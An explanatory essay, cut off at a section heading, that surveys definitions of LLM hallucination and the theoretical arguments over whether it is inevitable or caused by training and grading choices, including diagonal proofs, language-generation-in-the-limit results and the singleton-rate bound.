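# Is LLM hallucination a fundamental flaw or a misuse problem, and does expert review solve it?

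## What hallucination is and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Much of their output is accurate, but some is wrong, and the wrong answers are as fluent and confident as the right ones. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a language model.

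Few people deny that LLMs hallucinate. The dispute is over why they do, whether anyone can stop it, and how much it matters when a competent person reads the output before using it.

### From a question to a false answer

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 11 May 2025, he and his co-workers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading freely downloadable model at the time, for the day and month of his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*).

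To produce such an answer, the program cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, without looking anything up at any step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

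The probabilities come from training. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, points out that this text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

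This works very well where language follows a pattern. Many sentences have a date after the words "was born on", so a base model will reliably put a well-formed date there. But there is no pattern to which date belongs to which person. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often in the training text. A private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never, so training gives the model little reason to favour one date over another. Because a date still normally comes next, the model spreads the probability over many dates, and 364 of the 365 possible birthdays are wrong.

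DeepSeek-V3, however, is not a base model. Developers turn base models into assistants through later stages of training, called post-training. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, names reinforcement learning from human feedback as the typical technique, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to steer the model towards helpful behaviour. Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai's question invited the model to abstain, but it produced a date anyway. Pretraining had left it without the fact, and post-training did not get it to abstain. Much of the dispute is about which of these two failures is to blame.

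Retrieval might have helped. A system with retrieval searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model predicts its answer from text that may contain the date. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, published in Communications of the ACM, that retrieval doesn't change the model itself. If no page lists the birthday, the system still has to guess or abstain.

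### False compared with what?

The birthday answer is wrong about the world, and correcting it requires a fact from outside the conversation. A model can also contradict a document the user supplies. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a news article in which a company's revenue of $2.1 billion misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. In the model's summary, the company exceeded expectations. A reader can spot this mistake using the article alone.

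"Hallucination" originally meant an error relative to a source text. According to Liu and colleagues, the term began in machine translation, for output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any statement that the source did not support, even a true one. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to cover false statements in general.

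Researchers mostly agree that an error is intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text, but they define "extrinsic" in different ways. In older usage, an extrinsic error was a statement that the source could neither confirm nor refute. Kalai and colleagues use the term for a statement that contradicts the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, restricts it to inconsistency with the training data and treats factual correctness as a separate subject.

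That last choice has odd results. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo, 2021" when someone asks it in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues do not count this false answer as a hallucination, because it matches the training data. But if someone gives a model a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the Games took place according to the document, they do count the true answer, "Paris", as a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

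Liu and colleagues ask anyone who reports a hallucination to specify three things: the body of facts that counts as true, the part of it that the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Their test case is a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. That answer is a hallucination if the standard is the passage, but not if it is the real world. A companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), applies the scheme to small grid worlds, chess and a computer terminal, where software has a complete record of the facts and can check each claim against it.

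Ordinary reasoning mistakes are also distinct from hallucination, at least in principle, because the facts are right but the conclusion or plan is bad. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with agents, which are models that operate software. An agent that reads a web page correctly but then takes a poor route has made a planning error, while one that reports clicking a button that isn't on the page has hallucinated.

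In practice, hallucinations are hard to separate from other errors. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues class this as an intrinsic hallucination because the prompt itself contains the right answer. It could equally be called a counting mistake, probably caused by the model processing tokens rather than letters. Liu and colleagues also want to exclude cases where training has pushed a model to sound confident when it is uncertain, but these are hard to identify from the output alone. A made-up birthday contains a false claim and so meets their formal definition, and the output "15-06" doesn't show whether the model had stored a wrong date or none.

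Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sort errors by behaviour instead. They single out answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from misconceptions that a model has learned from bad data and repeats consistently, and from systematic failures of reasoning. The distinction matters to an engineer because asking again exposes only the arbitrary errors, but a person who has to act on the answer must find the consistent ones too.

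They call the arbitrary errors "confabulations", and others would like that word to replace "hallucination" altogether. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, while confabulation means filling gaps in memory with false details and no intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "confabulation" fits better because a language model perceives nothing but does make things up. They concede that the word is less familiar. It also describes a failure of human memory, so the complaint about treating software as a person still applies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted the word in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), but with a much wider meaning that includes contradictions of the prompt and of the model's own earlier statements. Changing the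 word has therefore not settled the definition, and Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is now too established to replace.

Even when everyone agrees on which answers are wrong, a "hallucination rate" depends on the denominator. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. The model was therefore wrong on 26% of all questions, 54% of those it attempted and 33% of those it did not get right. Each rate is a reasonable measure of something different, so two models' rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

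### Four claims that travel together

In arguments about hallucination, four claims tend to travel together, and they need separate evidence.

One claim is that a system that learns by fitting the statistics of text will sometimes produce falsehoods, whatever its developers do. There are proofs of versions of this claim, beginning with Kalai and Vempala's (2023) lower bound on the hallucination rate of pretrained models, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Shao (2025) reaches a similar view without the mathematics in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, holding that hallucinations will persist as long as next-token prediction does.

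A rival view is that hallucination comes from training and grading, which developers can change. On this view, pretraining pushes models towards false answers, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" sustain that pressure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the birthday research published in *Nature*, makes the fullest case. It calls hallucination an unintended outcome "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

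Another claim is that users cause the harm by asking vague questions, choosing the wrong tool or passing answers on unread. *A guide to prompt design*, written for people who run healthcare simulations, warns that a loose prompt like "make a diabetes case" can add irrelevant liver or kidney disease to the case. The last claim is that expert review removes the problem because a qualified person checks the output and stops errors before they reach anyone they could hurt.

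Writers easily slip from one of these to another. Cossio (2025) argues in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that because hallucination is inevitable, deployment needs continuous human oversight. Oversight may well be needed, but a proof that models err is not evidence that people notice the errors. The prompt-design guide lists verification among the ways to reduce fabricated information, but checking an answer afterwards only changes whether somebody acts on it, not what the model produced. Shao holds that the errors are built in, and also writes that vague or conflicting prompts make them more likely. These claims are compatible but suggest rather different remedies.

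No claim on the list settles any of the others. Even if the errors are unavoidable, a wrong date for Kalai's birthday does him almost no harm when he is the reader, because he knows the right date and can correct it in a second. If better grading would end hallucination altogether but developers have not yet adopted it, a clerk who uses today's model to fill in the birthdays of a thousand little-known people must still look up every one, which is the work the clerk hoped to avoid.

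Deciding who is to blame for an error does not settle what caused it either. If the clerk sends off the list unchecked, that is careless use, but the dates were wrong before the clerk received them. One grouping that NIST suggests includes both faults, with confabulation among the model's technical risks and over-reliance under human misuse. Bad prompting cannot explain the birthday answers, since Kalai's prompt was precise and allowed the model not to answer.

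The two claims about the cause can both be true. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, so a proof that hallucination is inevitable must assume something that rules this program out. It may assume that the model's probabilities match those of its training text in a certain way, or that every question has a single correct output, which makes abstaining an error. Whether developers can drop that assumption and still have a useful model is a practical question.

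So the disagreement is about things that can be measured. Can a model learn to abstain on questions it would get wrong without also refusing many it would get right? How often do current models err in ordinary work? Error rates can vary widely between models on a single test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models with invented species names and found false-answer rates from 0.5% to 92%. What share of errors can a careful user prevent by how they word the prompt and which tasks they choose? What share of the mistakes does a qualified reviewer find when reading fluent output at working speed, given the known tendency to accept a machine's suggestions with too little scrutiny? How long does proper checking take, compared with doing the job without the model?

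## The case that hallucination is built into language models

Some researchers argue that part of this dispute can be settled without measurement, because language models produce falsehoods by their nature. Their arguments draw on computability theory, the theory of language learning, elementary probability and philosophy. These arguments rest on different assumptions and reach different conclusions, so each needs its own reply.

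### A truth built to defeat every model

A widely quoted proof appears in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper avoids the problem of defining truth in the real world by setting up a simpler, formal world, in which a function called the ground truth specifies exactly one correct output for every possible input string. It defines a model as any computer program that takes a string and always returns one. Because training changes the program, the paper treats each stage of training as a separate program. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage, its output differs from the ground truth on at least one input.

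The proof uses diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It starts with a numbered list of programs. The list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which covers all current language models. The possible inputs are also numbered, and the programs' outputs fill a table with one row for each program.

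Now choose the correct answers, one input at a time. For input 0, choose anything except the output of program 0. For input 1, choose anything except the output of program 1, and so on down the diagonal. In this small example the outputs are numbers, and the rule is to add one to the entry in bold:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Program 1 | 4 | **1** | 9 |
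| Program 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Program 2 happens to get input 0 right, but it gets input 2 wrong. Every program on the list is wrong on at least one input, because the rule makes the correct answer for that input differ from the program's answer.

A small change to the argument makes every program wrong on infinitely many inputs. If the correct answer to input n is chosen to differ from the outputs of programs 1 through n, then program 5 is wrong on input 5 and every later input. The argument also works for a list of one program, so Xu and colleagues conclude that every computable model hallucinates under some ground truth, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. A model also cannot remove all its hallucinations by checking its own output, because the model and its checking routine together form another program, to which the same argument applies.

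"Inevitable" here means only that, for any model, there is a possible truth that the model gets wrong on some inputs. The proof does not show that the model is wrong on most of the questions people ask, or even on one of them. It starts with the models and then constructs a truth to contradict them, but nobody chose the real facts about birthdays or company revenue that way.

Xu and colleagues cross this gap by treating the formal world as part of the real one. Their examples are mostly tasks that need more computing time than a model has. A complete list of the strings of length n over a two-letter alphabet has 2^n entries, so any program with the running-time limit above must fail once n is large enough. They tried this task on several models from 2023 and 2024. Llama 2 failed at three letters, while GPT-4 managed six but failed at seven, where the full answer is 128 strings, or 896 characters.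 A laptop can print that list instantly, so the failure at seven reflects a weakness of those particular models, not the theorem's limit. Few people would also call an incomplete list a hallucination.

The paper also includes some large exemptions. Its main theorem assumes that a model learns only from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and Xu and colleagues say that it does not apply to a model that also draws on a search engine or a database. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although the argument applies again once a model that has declined many questions answers an unfamiliar one. They also show in an appendix that, for any collection of computable truths that a program can list one after another, some model can learn each of them from a finite number of examples and then make no errors.

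The most direct reply is that the theorem is true but has little practical importance. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, first strengthen the theorem by constructing a single ground truth under which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. They then point out that an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, 3 with probability one eighth, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are above 20, but the chance of the machine printing one of them is less than one in a million. Likewise, a model could be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make errors in use, because hardly anyone would ever type those inputs.

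Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the ground truth, training can push the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level. Their conditions are:

- The training questions come independently from the same distribution as the questions the model will later face.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough data. Developers can work out in advance how much is enough only if they know roughly how long the inputs tend to be.

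The program in their proof, called a rote memorizer, stores every training question with its answer. It returns the stored answer when the same question comes up again and otherwise returns an empty string. With enough data, the stored questions cover nearly everything anyone will ask, but the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible inputs of 20 characters, and the proof requires more training examples than that. Suzuki and colleagues do not think real models need nearly this much data, but they prove that no algorithm avoids the exponential growth unless it exploits some regularity in language.

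This is a good reply to the diagonal argument. If a chatbot gets facts wrong, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not a limit set by computability theory. But the reply offers users little reassurance, because developers do not train models under the conditions it assumes. Web text contains errors, and people's questions do not follow the distribution of web text. The memorizer also avoids falsehoods only by returning a blank answer to every question it has not seen. That blank may still count as an error under the formal definition, but in ordinary terms it is a very strict form of abstention.

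In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu of Temple University (2025) disputes the assumption that future questions will resemble the training data. Xu also rejects the diagonal argument, partly because real inputs have a limited length, so a training set could in theory contain them all, and partly because "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer. Xu still concludes that hallucination is inevitable, because in an open world the future may not follow the past, and any system will sometimes generalise wrongly. An example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and so expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered.

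Bowen Xu separates false generalisation from false memorisation, in which the output contradicts a fact in the training data, and which developers can in principle correct. Abstention only partly solves false generalisation, because a model should be able to answer some questions it has not seen. For example, a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to answer 1 × 2. A second model trained to detect errors would not solve the problem, since it must also generalise to new cases. This explains why some error remains, but it is equally true of every learner, including people, and it gives no estimate of how much error to expect.

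### Breadth against correctness

Another group of proofs is more informative because it shows what a model must give up to stop making errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game that begins with a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, and when the game is applied to hallucination, it can stand for the set of all true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language as the target and reveals its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must produce a new one from the target, and it is never told whether it has succeeded.

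Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 studied a harder version of this problem, in which the algorithm must name the target. They showed that this is impossible for most collections of interest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for every such list, some algorithm can produce new strings and make only finitely many errors before being right from then on.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how an algorithm can avoid errors but miss part of the target. Suppose the target is either all integers or all integers from some minimum upwards, such as −5 or −100. The opponent reveals 3, −2, 7 and 0. An algorithm that always adds one to the highest number so far will produce 8, which is correct whatever the target is. It will never make an error, but it will also never produce −1, which must belong to the target.

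Breadth adds the requirement that the algorithm eventually be able to produce every unseen member of the target. If the lowest number so far is −5, the algorithm must at some point settle on −5 as the floor, in case it is. The opponent can then reveal −6, wait for the algorithm to settle on −6, reveal −7, and continue forever. The target is then the set of all integers, and the algorithm never settles on it. If the algorithm instead assumes that there is no floor when there is one, it will hallucinate by producing numbers outside the target.

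Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm behaves similarly. Early in the game it generates too widely and makes errors, and later it draws on increasingly sparse parts of the target. They left open whether any method could do better.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most collections a large class of methods cannot achieve both consistency and breadth. In their model, the training examples are random samples rather than chosen by an opponent, which is closer to how developers train a model. A generator is consistent if, as the training set grows, the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen valid string goes to one. If a collection's target cannot be identified in Gold's sense, no generator that works token by token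 achieves both.

The proof is by contradiction. For a program that emits one token at a time, one can compute whether a given string is among its potential outputs. If those outputs came to match the target exactly, anyone could test the candidate languages against them to identify the target, which Gold and Angluin had ruled out. This result is more serious than the diagonal argument because the list of possible truths is countable and is fixed before the algorithm is chosen. Kalavasis and colleagues also compare the two results, and argue that Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's definition demands so much that impossibility becomes far easier to prove. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, also found that the trade-off is inherent in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game. A follow-up by the Yale group, *On Characterizations for Language Generation*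 (2024), extended that conclusion to all the formal definitions of breadth in earlier work.

The impossibility holds, however, when the training data consist only of valid examples, as in an idealised version of pretraining. If the algorithm also receives invalid strings, marked as invalid, it can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable collection. In the integer game, an algorithm that has seen −5 and then learns that −6 does not belong can identify −5 as the lowest number in the set. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training, which tells a model what not to output. The guarantee again applies only in the limit, and developers can label only a small share of possible falsehoods.

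Even without such labels, the trade-off is milder than it first appeared. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found that an algorithm can cover a positive fraction of the target, though not all of it, while making only finitely many errors. Later work by the same pair raised the guaranteed fraction to one half, according to Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. No algorithm can guarantee more, since the opponent may reveal half of the strings before the algorithm generates them.

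Time pressure brings back some of the conflict between breadth and avoiding hallucination. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) counts a string only if the algorithm produces it before a deadline, and more plausible strings have earlier deadlines. In the worst case, if an algorithm eventually stops making errors, the share of the target it covers drops to zero. If it may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero, the guarantee of covering one half returns, provided the deadlines are not too tight. In this model, timely breadth therefore requires some hallucination, but the rate of hallucination can keep falling.

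In all these games the algorithm must produce a string at every turn. A chatbot can decline to answer, which reduces its breadth but not its correctness. DeepSeek-V3 could have said that it did not know Kalai's birthday and lost very little breadth. The theorems rule out a model that learns from true examples alone and can produce every truth without ever producing a falsehood. A user who wants either a correct answer or an honest "I don't know" is asking for much less than that.

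Abstention requires a way to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, which the proofs do not supply. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making errors, but it cannot detect when it has stopped.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a trade-off within a single answer by treating a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge to contribute. When they compete over a fact they share, no way of combining them can do all of the following: report the knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what the components supplied, keep every relevant component contributing, and give the best available answer. The theorem concerns excess confidence under the paper's stated rules for measuring it, and Karpowicz says explicitly that it does not prove the answer false.

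In the paper's example, a model has information that two countries were negotiating a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, or it could report the talks and add that the outcome is unknown. Karpowicz objects that users may find the second reply irritating and unsatisfying. Many would still prefer it to an invented tariff cut, so the example makes the choice look easier than the theorem does.

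### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a much simpler argument in talks in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance. The chance falls below one half at 69 tokens, or about fifty words. LeCun concluded that models that generate text token by token cannot be made reliable without a major redesign.

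The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. LeCun himself called independence a very strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Most tokens in a real answer are very unlikely to be wrong, because grammar or the preceding words almost determine them. The risk is concentrated in a few places, such as the day and month in a sentence about a birthday. A 500-token biography may contain only twenty such places. Errors also cluster, because a model that has produced a wrong date will often build on it in the next sentence. For a given average number of errors per answer, clustering leaves more answers with no errors.

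The other assumption is that a mistake is permanent. A model cannot normally delete a token, but it can write more tokens that correct earlier ones, and everything after that depends on the correction too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that began to re-examine its earlier steps during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Coding agents run a program, read the error message and try again. If these checks repair 99 of every 100 errors, the error rate in the formula falls from 1% per token to 0.01%, and a 500-token answer is correct about 95% of the time.

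METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

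A task that takes 27 hours of skilled work needs far more than 69 tokens. If it took a model 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would put the chance of a fatal, uncorrected error at about seven in a million per token. So compounding errors have not set the fixed limit on the length of useful work that the argument predicted.

Part of the argument survives. A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and high reliability is much harder to reach. If the risk of failure were constant per hour of work, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Errors are also unusually easy to catch in software, because a broken program often produces visible evidence of the fault. Rereading an invented birthday produces no such evidence, so a model without retrieval has nothing to correct it with.

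In any case, compounding cannot be the main explanation of hallucination. DeepSeek-V3 got Kalai's birthday wrong in an answer only a few tokens long.

### No concern for truth

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow, makes a philosophical version of the argument that is not about the number of errors. It uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true or false, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it.

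Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the system's purpose is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it, whether or not it is true. They leave more open whether it is also hard bullshit, which depends on whether a program can have intentions in the relevant sense.

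Like Smith and colleagues, they object to the word "hallucination". They argue that the same process produces both true and false sentences, so a false sentence is not a malfunction. This accurately describes pretraining, which uses unlabelled text.

One objection is that Frankfurt was describing a speaker's attitude, and a computer program may have no attitudes. The category of soft bullshit avoids this problem because it requires no intention, but that also makes it very broad. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rely on thermometers. We can therefore infer little from a device's indifference about how often it is wrong, which depends on what its makers built it to track and how well they succeeded.

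Post-training also weakens the premise about purpose. Developers now reward models for solving mathematical problems correctly and for writing programs that pass tests. If "concern for truth" means that the process favours true outputs over false ones, these models have some of it, at least on such tasks. A defender of the thesis can reply that much other post-training relies on human raters, who reward what looks true to them. This is a fair point where raters cannot easily check an answer, but it makes the thesis a claim about particular training methods, which developers can change, rather than about language models as such.

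Pretraining is more connected to the facts than the argument implies. Much text describes the world accurately, so a program that predicts text well will reproduce many facts, such as Einstein's birthday, as a by-product. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that fluency is no evidence of truth and that a confident tone should not reassure the reader. But their thesis could hold whether a model is wrong half the time or almost never.

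### Some error, but no rate

These arguments show that a model with finite training will get some answers wrong if it must answer every possible question. They also show that a model that learns only from true examples cannot, in general, produce every true statement without also producing some false ones. They do not show that a model must state a falsehood when it could decline to answer.

Most of these proofs also don't establish how often errors will occur. They are equally compatible with a model that is wrong on one question in ten and one that is wrong on one in ten million. A result from Panigrahi and colleagues shows why theory of this kind cannot settle the rate. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages, too large for any numbered list, that an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower. Nobody has shown which rate, if any, applies to ordinary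 questions about the world. LeCun's formula produces numbers only after someone has measured e. The exception is Kalai and Vempala's lower bound, which ties the error rate of a calibrated base model to the share of facts that its training text mentions only once.

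## The case that training and grading cause it, so developers can fix it

The main rival view also starts from Kalai and Vempala's bound. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang set out this view in a preprint in September 2025 and in final form in *Nature* in April 2026. They combine a theorem about pretraining with an argument about how developers test their models. If they are right, hallucination persists because of choices that developers and test designers could make differently.

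### Why predicting text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues begin their pretraining argument with "Is-It-Valid" (IIV), a task easier than writing in which a program labels each statement as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A program can learn to reject the misspelling "Greatings", but nothing in the sentence "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" shows that it is false.

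Any language model can attempt the task, because it assigns a probability to every text. One simply labels a text valid if the model's probability for it is above some threshold. The theorem then ties the errors a model makes when it writes to the errors it makes as a classifier:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model mislabels in the IIV task, with the threshold set at 1/|E|.
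- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

The proof considers texts above and below the threshold separately. The mislabelled texts above it are errors classified as valid. Each appears in the IIV task with probability 1/(2|E|), because errors make up half of the task and are all equally likely. The model generates each one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as large, so these texts add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

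Below the threshold, the mislabelled texts are valid ones labelled as errors. Suppose they make up a share b of the training distribution, and so b/2 of the task. The model gives the texts below the threshold a total probability within δ of b. At most |V|/|E| of that belongs to valid texts, because there are |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors therefore have a probability of at least b − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

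The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as in the case of a single birthday. Suppose the training text never gives a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels them all as errors. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the task, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem puts the error rate at at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.73%.

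The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Developers adjust the model to minimise its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution, but the model gives them a total probability of only 60%. Multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor slightly above 1, and shrinking the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this factor has magnitude δ, so if δ is far from zero, training should find this easy improvement. Similarly, if a forecaster's predictions average a 60% chance of rain in a town where it rains on 70% of days, raising every prediction a little would improve them without any better understanding of the weather.

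Measurements of one well-known model, GPT-4, support this case. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reprints OpenAI's charts of the model's results on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probability the model assigned to an answer was close to how often that answer was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was worse.

### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts, the theorem gives a number based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

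Suppose a small body of text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two private people once each, in obituaries. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, or 20%. If one of the ten mentions is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine do not include that person. By the same reasoning, the next birthday mentioned outside this text has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to someone the text does not cover. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and statisticians still use it to judge how much a sample has missed.

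A base model has no information about those people. If it is calibrated, it still gives a date about as often as the training text would, and that date is nearly always wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact theorem subtracts three corrections: δ, 2/364 for birthdays, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and a δ of zero, the corrections total about one percentage point, leaving 19%. With a million, the sampling term alone is 12 points. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly tight, because a simple program comes very close to it by memorising every fact it has seen and otherwise guessing as often as the text gives an answer.

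The 20% applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text, where Einstein appears many times. A base model can be expected to do far worse on a list of little-known people. The names of capital cities appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

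Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to fix this. The *Nature* version of the theorem allows for such examples, unlike Kalai and Vempala's original, and the bound still holds. A calibrated model learns to say "I don't know" as often as it appears in the text. But people write it about things they do not know, which are not necessarily the things missing from the model's training.

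Other errors come from a model that is badly suited to the task, and these are easier to fix. The trigram models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it has seen. Newer models use far more context and do not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly, though this method cannot recover a fact the model never saw, such as a person's birthday.

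### Why a model that abstains escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues write in a preprint that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample to inevitability is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It never hallucinates because it answers only what it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

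The formula allows this because of δ. Suppose that when an obscure person's birthday comes up in the training text, the text gives the date half the time and says it is unknown the other half. A model that always abstains puts all its probability on "I don't know", which has a probability of one half in the text, so δ is 1/2. The true date makes up a quarter of the IIV task and the model mislabels it, so err_iiv is 1/4. The bound becomes 2 × 1/4 − 2/364 − 1/2, which is below zero, so the theorem doesn't require this model to make any errors.

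In this argument, calibration means only that a model produces statements about as often as they occur in its training text. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% likely to be right is not calibrated in this sense, because it abstains where the text would give an answer. Its confidence may still match its accuracy, which is what its users need.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits guarantee some baseline of hallucination and that grading then amplifies it. Its disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. They accept a baseline for any model that has to reproduce the statistics of text, and the diagonal argument establishes one for any model that must answer every question. Neither requirement applies to an assistant developers have trained to decline some questions.

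### How grading rewards a guess

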